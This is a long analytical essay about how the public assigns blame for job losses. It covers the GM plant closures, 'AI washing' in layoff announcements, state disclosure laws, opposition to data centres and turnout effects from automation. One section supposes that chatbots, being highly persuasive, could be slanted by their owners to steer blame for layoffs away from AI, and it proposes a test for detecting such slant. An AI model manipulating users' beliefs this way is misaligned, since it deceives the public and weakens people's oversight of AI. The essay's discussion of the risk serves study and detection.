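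That test works for housing because each application gets a decision that someone can check. Much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry people will lose doesn't come from decisions about individual cases. A government that no longer needs people's work or taxes may give them less attention, and they would have no refusal letter to compare with anyone else's.

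## Who tells the public what caused its losses

Someone who loses her job was probably not present when her managers decided to cut it. She may not know how sales were going or what software the company was about to buy, and her neighbours know even less. Most people therefore depend on explanations from politicians, employers, the press and, increasingly, AI systems. Many of these sources have something to gain from a particular explanation.

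### The General Motors closures

In late 2018 General Motors (GM) announced it would close five plants in the United States and Canada. *Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger, 2024) describes how people disagreed about who or what was to blame. President Trump, who had promised to save factory jobs, blamed the company and its chief executive. GM cited market conditions and the need to cut costs. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio blamed Trump for failing to negotiate a strong enough replacement for the North American trade agreement. Some industry experts pointed to Trump's new tariffs, which had cost GM $493 million in the first quarter of that year.

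Newspapers want readers, but most gain little by protecting either the company or the president. Brutger and Guisinger collected articles from the 100 days after GM closed its plants in Lordstown, Ohio, and Oshawa, Ontario, and recorded whom or what each blamed. More than 89 per cent blamed the government, GM or market forces, most often market forces. About a quarter of the articles in each country blamed the government, but American articles were more than twice as likely as Canadian ones to blame GM.

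This variety suggests that journalists were not simply repeating what politicians told them. It also meant readers got contradictory explanations. Eight per cent of the American articles said low tariffs had exposed GM to foreign competition, and 9 per cent said high tariffs had raised its costs.

Brutger and Guisinger then tested whether such explanations change whom people blame. In the summer of 2020 they showed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians a short news report on the closures. Some people read only that the plants were closing and how many jobs would be lost, and others also read one of four explanations. Everyone then chose failed government policies, failed GM management, or some other reason as the cause of the closures. The table shows the answers for the basic report and three of the explanations, calculated from the study's average effects.

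| Explanation in the news report | Blame the government (%) | Blame GM (%) | Other reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 51 | 31 |
| High tariffs raised GM's costs | 45 | 33 | 22 |
| Low tariffs let in foreign competition | 34 | 44 | 22 |
| The pandemic | 18 | 39 | 43 |

The two tariff stories contradict each other, but both moved blame from GM to the government. The pandemic explanation also reduced blame for GM somewhat, although the company had announced the real closures more than a year before the pandemic began. The remaining explanation, market conditions, had a less certain effect.

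Half of the people who read no explanation blamed the company, so an employer in GM's position benefits from giving a reason outside its control. AI could be such a reason. The experiment did not test technology as an explanation, but Ladreit's article about automation slightly increased the share of people who thought firms were justified in replacing workers.

American conservatives were less willing than liberals to blame the government when the story criticised high tariffs, which they associated with Trump. Changes in blame had little effect on which policies people supported. The story about high tariffs raised blame for the government by 27 percentage points but support for freer trade by only about 5. The story about foreign competition lowered support for freer trade by 3 points, and none of the explanations changed support for retraining or help with wages. Experiments that infer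 blame from policy views could therefore miss large changes in blame.

### What politicians say about AI and jobs

Politicians want an explanation that voters will believe and that doesn't count against their own record. By 2026, some in both American parties were attributing job losses to AI. In *Hawley, Warner to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Revealing Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Sen. Josh Hawley's office quotes the Missouri Republican as saying that AI "is already replacing American workers" and could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. Hawley was introducing a bill with Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, to count the jobs lost to AI. Warner was more careful. His office quotes him in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) as wanting "a clear picture" of AI's effect on the workforce.

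Sara Jacobs, a Californian Democrat who co-sponsors a House version of the bill, was more cautious still. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes her as saying that nobody yet knows when, how or to what extent AI will transform the workforce. So supporters of the same bill disagree about whether AI's effect on the workforce is already known.

Other Democrats and their allies direct their anger at companies. Garekar (2026) reports in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* that Senator Elizabeth Warren warned of an existential threat from corporate automation and called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies to create a public wealth fund, arguing that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity. Warren and Hawley could disagree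 about who should pay for a clerk's job loss even if they agreed about its cause.

Blaming AI for job losses would be more awkward for Trump. His administration champions AI as essential to American competitiveness, as Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) notes, so any job loss he attributed to AI would count against his own policy. In his 2025 proclamation on skilled-worker visas, he blamed the hiring of foreign workers instead. Wu's argument would predict this, but the proclamation may also reflect his views on visas.

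A politician's account can change when public opinion does. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, once promoted AI and started Empire AI, a publicly funded research programme. WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) describes how she has since presented herself as a sceptic. In May 2026 she said she was not considering a full moratorium on data centres. A few months later she imposed one of up to a year and promoted it heavily in her re-election campaign. Hochul may have changed her mind for good reasons, as concern about AI was growing and whistleblowers were speaking out. But voters can't easily tell whether she has learned more about AI or is responding to their opinions.

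### Why employers mention AI, and why they keep quiet

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. According to Giella, employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total. In the same months of 2025 they cited it for 54,694, or under 5 per cent.

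AI's share rose so steeply partly because employers announced far fewer cuts of other kinds. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total for those months at 692,510, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier, with government cuts alone falling by 92 per cent. The number of AI cuts more than doubled, but they would have made up only 12 per cent of the total if it had stayed at the previous year's level.

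Some of the attributions are loose. In Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), Andy Challenger says that Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" large cuts to AI. The count also includes planned cuts, some of which are years away. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

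The categories also overlap. *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026), a report on the same figures by the Russian news agency Interfax, lists the main reasons for the cuts employers announced in November 2026. Market and economic conditions accounted for 25,107 cuts, AI for 20,992, closures for 10,074 and restructuring for 8,092. A company that closes an office after a bad year because software can handle the remaining work could reasonably give any of these reasons.

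Critics accuse some companies of "AI washing", which means blaming AI for cuts they made for other reasons. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, says that citing AI looks better to investors than admitting to weak demand or overhiring (Fortune, 2026). In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, cited by The Daily Upside, 59 per cent said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better" with stakeholders than money trouble. This is weak evidence of what executives do, because Resume.org is a careers website and hiring managers don't usually write a company's announcements. Sam Altman of OpenAI also says that some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. He may be right, but he sells AI and benefits if people blame it less.

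HCAMag's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that employers blamed tariffs for fewer than 8,000 job losses in 2025 and AI for more than 54,000, a gap that economists found hard to believe. The GM experiment suggests that tariffs would have been a good excuse if companies cared only about what the public thought of them. Perhaps they cared more about investors, or did not want to criticise the president's policy.

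Citing AI as the reason for layoffs often doesn't please investors. In August, researchers who had studied AI-linked layoffs wrote in Fortune (2026) that the average change in share price after an announcement was close to zero. Shares in Block, a payments company, jumped, but the reaction to more than half of the announcements was negative or close to zero. This counts against the idea that AI washing raises share prices, though executives may believe that it does.

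Many companies that attribute job cuts to AI are being neither fully honest nor fully dishonest. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* mentions a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 60 per cent of whom said they had reduced staff because they expected savings from AI. The research firm Forrester adds that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs have no tested software ready to do the work. An executive who cuts 50 jobs because she expects AI to do the work next year is telling the truth when she says AI was the reason. But if the software then fails and the remaining staff work longer hours, AI has not replaced the workers who were laid off.

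Other employers have reasons to hide AI's role. In an interview excerpted in Onwards HR's *Bloomberg* (2025), Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells human-resources software, says there is "real reputational risk" in attributing a layoff to AI. Staff who keep their jobs may wonder who is next. In a survey by the consulting firm Mercer, cited by Quartz, the share of employees concerned about losing their job to AI rose from 28 per cent in 2024 to 40 per cent in the 2026 report. The Quartz article also praises ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, for not mentioning AI when it explained 1,700 job cuts as a way to remove layers of management.

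Employers can also present AI as something that is simply happening to them. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that jobs disappear because of laws, economic conditions and corporate strategies. It also argues that seeing AI as a force of nature benefits the companies that sell it and employers who can pay less because their workers are afraid. A worker who sees AI this way may blame nobody for her layoff.

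### What layoff notices record

Governments could learn what caused some job losses by asking employers, and New York was the first American state to try. Employers there must notify the state before a mass layoff. Since March 2025 the notification form has included a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. Employers answer by ticking a box and then name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

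More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York’s Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reports that the companies included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, both of which use AI. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) also names Morgan Stanley.

Meanwhile, companies were giving the public a very different impression. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) lists job cuts from the first three months of 2026, including about 30,000 at Oracle, 16,000 at Amazon, 11,000 at Dell and 4,000 at Block, and says that almost all of these companies gave AI-related restructuring as the main reason. The size of such cuts can also be uncertain. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that Oracle's annual filing showed its workforce falling by about 21,000 over the whole financial year.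 Hiring in other parts of the company might explain the difference.

Amazon's public explanation and its blank box in New York could both be honest. Suppose a company cuts 100 jobs to save $15 million and spends the money on AI for a different department. It announces in a press release that the cuts are part of an AI restructuring, which is true. On the form, it reports that automation did not contribute to the layoffs, which is also defensible, since no machine does the work of those 100 people. A researcher would count 100 jobs lost to AI from the press release but none from the form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

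An employer's answer on a form is weak evidence of why people lost their jobs, even when the question is clear. The employer knows that journalists, unions and politicians may read the answer, and outsiders can't easily check it. Managers may not know the answer themselves, because they rarely work out how many people they would have dismissed without the software.

Notices also miss smaller and slower losses. California requires notice of a mass layoff only when it affects at least 50 people at one site. Suppose software lets a company there cut 120 jobs. The company doesn't replace 60 people who leave, and it dismisses 30 at each of two large offices. It doesn't have to file a notice for any of the 120 jobs.

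Several states have passed stricter rules. From 2027, a California employer that decides AI or other automation caused a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" must state at the top of the layoff notice that it is for a technology displacement. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* explains that the notice must also describe the technology and the tasks it will take over, and that the state will publish a summary every quarter. But Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law keeps the threshold of 50 people. An employer can also avoid the statement by deciding that the software's part was not substantial. In 2026, Connecticut passed its own disclosure rules for layoffs, according to National Law Review's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* (2026).

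New York's legislature went further in June 2026 and passed a bill that would require employers with more than 50 staff to report each year on how AI had affected their workforce. The reports would include jobs left unfilled because of AI, which layoff notices don't cover. In August, the bill's supporters were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

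An earlier version of the bill included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, dropped the tax because she had no good answer for where the money would go. The tax would also have made the reports less reliable, since a company could have saved money by giving another reason for its cuts.

Hawley and Warner's bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require large companies and federal agencies across the country to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on layoffs and unfilled posts due to AI, and on the hiring and retraining that AI had led to, according to MeriTalk. The Senate bill went to the committee responsible for labour in November 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025). Jacobs and her colleagues introduced the House version in June 2026, and in December Giella still described the measure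 as one of several bills in Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce it.

If the bill became law, Americans would at least have regular figures from the same companies on both new and lost jobs, but those figures would still come from employers. Payroll records, such as those used in the research on young workers, are better evidence because nobody compiles them to explain a layoff, though researchers have to infer the cause.

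### Chatbots as a source

People can now ask an AI system why they lost their job. The companies that own these systems have an obvious interest in the answer, and the systems can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had competed at world championships.

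The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issue, researched it in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's persuasive advantage came from supplying more information, faster. When they limited an AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. This suggests that AI would be especially persuasive about the causes of job losses, where there is plenty of accurate information on every side. A chatbot could point out that employers cited AI for 21 per cent of the cuts they announced in 2026, or that 160 companies in New York filed layoff notices and none mentioned automation. Both statements are true,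 but someone who heard only one of them could be misled.

These experiments are good evidence that AI can persuade people in written conversation. The idea that AI systems or their owners would use this ability to steer blame away from themselves is conjecture. For this to happen on a large scale, many people would have to ask chatbots about job losses, the answers would have to favor the same explanation, and people would have to keep believing it after hearing others.

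An AI company would prefer the public to blame imports or bad management for layoffs. But it also wants employers to believe that its software can do their employees' work, and it can't easily tell employers this without employees hearing it too. Politicians and campaign groups could use the same technology to blame anyone they like, including AI companies.

The effect would depend on how many people asked. Suppose one adult in ten asks a slanted chatbot what caused job losses, and it persuades 5 in every 100 of them to stop blaming AI. In a country with 200 million adults, a million people, or half of one per cent, would change their minds. That could decide a close election, but it would hardly show in an opinion poll. If every adult asked, 5 per cent would change their minds, which is about as large as the effect of some news reports on support for trade in the GM experiment.

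Researchers can test a chatbot for this kind of slant by describing the invented town that lost 100 jobs, 60 to software and 10 to imports, and asking many times what the residents should blame. They would then change "software" to "tractors" and ask again. If the chatbot played down both technologies, it might just be repeating how people usually talk about trade and machines. Playing down only software would look more suspicious, though its owner might not have intended the slant, because a chatbot can pick one up from its training text.

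## Whether misdirected anger would still restrain AI

People can slow AI down without blaming it for anything. A woman who fights a data centre because of her electricity bill obstructs its owner as much as one who fears for her job. But voters who demand tariffs or lower immigration may have no effect on AI, or may even give companies more reason to use it. And people who think no government can help them may stop voting, which puts no pressure on anyone.

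### Mexican farm workers and farm machines

Limits on immigration can make workers more expensive, which gives employers a reason to replace them with machines. Suppose a grower can pick a tonne of tomatoes for $20 in wages or $23 by machine, so she hires pickers. The government then bars foreign workers, and growers competing for the remaining pickers push the cost up to $25. She and other growers buy machines, so demand for pickers falls and their pay can't stay much above $23 a tonne. Machines now do much of the work, and the pickers who keep their jobs earn at most about $3 more per tonne than before.

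The United States tried something close to this in the 1960s. Under an agreement that began in 1942, American farms hired Mexican seasonal workers known as braceros. The government stopped the programme at the end of 1964, excluding almost half a million Mexicans, in the hope of improving pay and employment for American farm workers.

Some states had depended on braceros far more than others, so *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compares how farm wages and employment changed across states after braceros were excluded. If the policy had worked, American farm workers should have gained most in the states that lost the most braceros.

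Clemens and colleagues found no detectable effect on wages or employment. Their data were precise enough to rule out the rise in wages that economic theory predicts if growers keep the same technology and crops. They found that growers had instead adopted methods that needed less labour and changed what they grew. California's tomato growers, for example, soon adopted a harvesting machine that had been available before the exclusion.

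Office work may not follow the same pattern. The $100,000 payment that President Trump imposed on new skilled-worker visas comes to about $33,000 a year for a programmer who stays three years. An employer who doesn't want to pay it could hire an American, move the job to India or give more of the work to AI. The bracero study doesn't show which of these employers would choose. Limits on skilled visas could also slow AI a little, because American AI companies employ many foreign engineers, although some of them would do the same work abroad.

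Tariffs can encourage automation too. Suppose a company imports a part for $10. Making it domestically would cost $14 by hand or $12 on an automated line. A 30 per cent tariff raises the price of the import to $13, so the company brings production home and automates it, which gives voters a factory but few jobs. If the tariff also covered imported robots and raised the cost of the automated line to $13.50, the company would keep importing.

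Chugunova and colleagues suggest how politics could produce this outcome. People hurt by trade keep voting, so politicians restrict imports, and firms that can no longer buy cheaply abroad invest in labour-saving machines. Workers at risk from automation would then be worse off because politicians had responded to voters hurt by trade. Chugunova and colleagues did not test this idea, so the case that tariffs speed up automation is weaker than the case about farm labour.

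### What opponents of data centres wanted

The campaigns against American data centres in 2025 and 2026 offer better evidence on whether anger about something else can restrain AI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use, local control and the economic impact of AI development among voters' concerns. In Washington State, residents also complained about noise, polluted groundwater and how much water the buildings would use, as Ford reports in *Is the honeymoon over for data centers in Washington?*

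Some of these complaints were about having no say. Brittany Anderson, an activist in Spokane, told Ford that she couldn't get a simple number for how much water or electricity the centres would use. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution and a lack of public oversight at a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI. These people had noticed a loss of control over a decision about a building, not over anything AI did.

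People often cited jobs as a reason to build data centres. When New York paused large projects, a plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the pause "kills good-paying union jobs", according to WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Phil Weiser, Colorado's governor-elect, sees data centres as a possible source of work in places losing coal-fired power plants. So someone worried about jobs could reasonably support or oppose data centres, depending on whether she was thinking of the people who build them or the people AI might replace.

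Lawmakers who took up complaints about data centres mostly left out objections to AI itself. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026) quotes Junie Joseph, a Colorado legislator who is drafting a pause on the largest centres, as saying "The concern is not about the technology itself". Bernard, who tracks data-centre bills for an environmental justice group, writes in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) that opposition to AI itself motivates some local activists but is almost entirely absent from state bills.

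### Local pauses, state rules and a federal bill

*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres. Most of these pauses gave officials time to write rules and were not outright bans. In November the council of Moreno Valley, California, stopped approving projects for 45 days while it considered a permanent ban. KVCR News' *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026) explains that state law requires a formal zoning process before a city can ban anything permanently, so the council will probably have to extend the pause.

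Even then, a ban might not survive in court. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), an article for lawyers, argues that a court would almost certainly strike down an absolute local ban, because a data centre is a lawful use of land. Some voters chose strict limits anyway. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse it. Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the November ballot measures.

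State legislatures have also become less generous to data-centre developers. Bernard found that about 32 per cent of the 2025 data-centre bills he reviewed offered new or larger incentives, compared with 11 per cent of those from 2026. By the end of July, 47 of the 2026 measures had passed. Of these, sixteen imposed new regulations, nine cut existing incentives, and twelve included data collection or a study. These are real changes, but a company that loses a tax break can still build a data centre.

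New York went furthest. In July Governor Kathy Hochul put a pause of up to a year on environmental permits for data centres that would use more than 50 megawatts, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and schools. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) describe plans in states that may follow.

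| State | Proposed or actual pause | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Up to one year, for centres above 50 megawatts | In force since July |
| Maine | Statewide pause | The governor vetoed it in April |
| New Mexico | Possibly 18 months, for new large-scale centres | The governor-elect has promised an order on her first day |
| Colorado | Until the state has rules to protect residents, water and energy prices | A legislator is drafting a bill |
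| Texas | An immediate pause | The governor-elect has called for one |

Some politicians have changed their minds quickly. Nathan Small, a New Mexico legislator, was an early backer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre site that will serve Oracle and OpenAI. He now supports a pause and says his constituents worry about electricity prices and water. Micaela Lara Cadena, who proposed a pause when colleagues called the idea "dead on arrival", told KRWG she fears that such new supporters will weaken the rules that follow a pause.

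Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Bernard calls one of the most severe proposals in the country. It would halt data center construction until Congress adopted comprehensive AI safety laws, broad protections for workers, and measures to protect local communities. A company could not resume construction just by paying for its own electricity.

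None of the federal data-centre bills that Bernard tracked had become law by the end of July. Only 14 of the 43 introduced in the current Congress proposed new regulations.

### Whether these limits slow AI or move it

A pause on data centres over electricity and water ends when the state has dealt with those problems. New York will lift its ban once officials finish the new standards, according to CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. If a data centre would add $10 a month to the bills of 100,000 households, a company spending billions on the site could afford to cover the total of $12 million a year. That would give the households what they asked for without changing the AI the centre runs.

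The limits had also delayed few projects by the time of the midterms. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed three developments with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts the industry expected to bring online by 2027. These are trade-press estimates, and a count of delayed projects does not include any that companies decided not to propose. Many of the bans are also too recent to have had much effect.

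Companies can also build somewhere else. Tech:NYC, a group whose members include Google and Meta, warned that New York's pause would encourage companies to do so. The group has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible because the computers that train an AI system don't have to be near the people who use it. Suppose a company plans ten sites with equal computing power, and local opposition blocks two of them. If the company moves both to another state and they open a year late, it has four-fifths of its planned computing power for that year and all of it afterward.

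Opposition in many places at once could do more. Aton notes that companies would have to lobby hundreds of local governments, whose differing rules add time and expense to projects. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest ones face delays. Hochul's order doesn't cover sites that small, but New York's legislature has passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, which would cover nearly all of them. As of July, Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it.

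Small sites are a poor substitute for large ones. The order will probably delay a planned 500-megawatt data centre in Genesee County, and a company would need about 17 sites of 30 megawatts to replace it, each with its own land, power connection and neighbours.

A national pause like the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose would stop companies from moving projects between states, though they could still build abroad. Even a worldwide halt to construction would leave existing data centres running, and an insurer could keep replacing clerks with software that already works. The evidence so far shows that anger about electricity and water can make AI more expensive and slower to expand in some places, but not that it has slowed AI development as a whole.

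Anger about data centres might still lead to rules on AI itself. When Hochul announced the pause, she also announced a new state office that will start by regulating advanced AI development and give developers a way to report serious safety incidents, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The office will begin to carry out a law that New York passed the year before, so the protests were not the original reason for those rules, though they may have made the rules easier for a governor to promote.

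### Fewer votes where there were more robots

Both tariffs and data-centre bans depend on people taking part in politics. Chugunova and colleagues found that robots reduced turnout in American counties but Chinese imports did not. They compared the number of votes in 2000, 2008 and 2016, and estimated how exposed each area's industries were to robots and to imports. Something else, such as weaker unions, might have affected both the use of robots and voting, so they predicted the spread of robots in American industries from the spread in the same industries in five European countries, where local American conditions could not have caused it.

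Their estimates imply that one more robot per thousand workers reduced turnout in presidential elections by about one percentage point, or 13 voters for every thousand workers. Earlier research had estimated that each such robot eliminated six jobs. About twice as many people stopped voting as lost work, which suggests that robots also discouraged people who still had jobs from voting. Over eight years, the loss came to about a million votes nationally.

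The number of votes in House elections may even have risen where Chinese imports had grown. To find out why the two shocks had different effects, Chugunova and colleagues ran their survey experiment with 835 Americans in early 2021. Each person read one version of a news article about layoffs at a factory and then said whether anyone could have prevented them. The versions differed only in the reason for the layoffs.

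| Reason for the layoffs | Nobody could have prevented them (%) | The federal government could have prevented them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 49.5 | 6 |
| Competition from imports | 30.3 | 21 |
| Restructuring | 36.8 | 3 |

If people think that nobody can stop automation, they have less reason to vote about it. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone voted, and people who read about automation agreed as strongly as the others that voting matters. They were also more likely than those who read about trade to say that politicians paid the problem too little attention. Hardly anyone thought the federal government could have prevented a restructuring. In the last column, people expect notably more of the government on trade, which politicians had been promising to fix for years.

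Politicians may have withdrawn as well. Chugunova and colleagues found that presidential campaigns showed fewer and cheaper television advertisements in areas with more robots, and that those advertisements were more likely to link jobs to trade. The fall in turnout remained after they allowed for campaign spending, so a lack of advertising does not fully explain it. Still, being ignored by parties could discourage people from voting, which would give parties even less reason to campaign for their votes.

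AI may not have the same effect as factory robots. It also threatens graduates, who vote more regularly than most people, and a ballot measure on a data centre gives voters something specific to decide. The voters who restricted data centres in 2026 clearly thought voting could achieve something.

### Speeches and petitions

People can also want the government to act on AI without doing anything about it themselves. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from the survey of 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians that found widespread pessimism about AI and work, carried out between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Among people who read no political statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45 per cent said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions about it.

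Other respondents first read an invented statement by a politician. An optimistic version promised new jobs and higher productivity, a pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and a balanced one described both possibilities. The optimistic statement lowered people's willingness to sign a petition by 3 percentage points, and the balanced one by 3.5 points.

The pessimistic statement, that AI would destroy jobs, raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 points but had no clear effect on willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians gain little by making AI an issue. Their results support the narrower claim that reassuring or balanced speeches slightly discourage people from acting and alarming ones don't encourage them.

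About 43 per cent of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did, even though signing takes little effort. The researchers could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so their main result shows only whether people said they would sign. When they surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again a couple of months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on the policies people wanted. The study has not been peer reviewed.

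Attitudes may have changed a lot since 2024. The survey took place before data centres became a major election issue and candidates could win support by attacking them. A politician who gave the pessimistic speech in 2026 might get a stronger response, particularly in a town where a developer has applied to build a data centre.

### How long voters have to correct a mistake

Blaming the wrong target matters less if people can correct the mistake later. A country that imposes a useless tariff loses some money but can repeal it after the next election. Gradual disempowerment may not allow this. By the time voters realize they have spent years fighting the wrong target, the government could need their work and taxes much less and so have less reason to listen to them.

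Suppose taxes on wages bring in 60 per cent of a government's revenue, this share falls by 10 points between elections, and ministers stop worrying about workers when it reaches 20 per cent. Voters then have four elections in which they still have influence, with the share at 60, 50, 40 and 30 per cent. If they use the first three to demand limits on immigration and turn their attention to AI only at the fourth, the government will by then depend on taxes from their wages half as much as it did at the start.

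This argument is untested, since nobody has measured how quickly people would lose influence this way or whether they could win it back. Governments also have other reasons to respond to voters, including elections. The models in which voters improve government by punishing bad results assume that politicians will keep needing their votes.

The argument also depends on how fast people lose influence. If it takes a century, they will have many elections in which to discover that they blamed the wrong target. If it takes two or three years, even voters who blame the right target may act too late. Misdirected anger does the most harm between these extremes, when voters have time to act but not enough to pursue the wrong target for several elections.

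In that case, even a delay that people win for the wrong reasons could be valuable if somebody uses the time. New York's pause gives officials up to a year to write standards for electricity and the environment. If the state also wanted people to keep control over who gets a loan, a job or a home, it would have to write separate rules, and most of the people whose complaints led to the pause did not ask for them.
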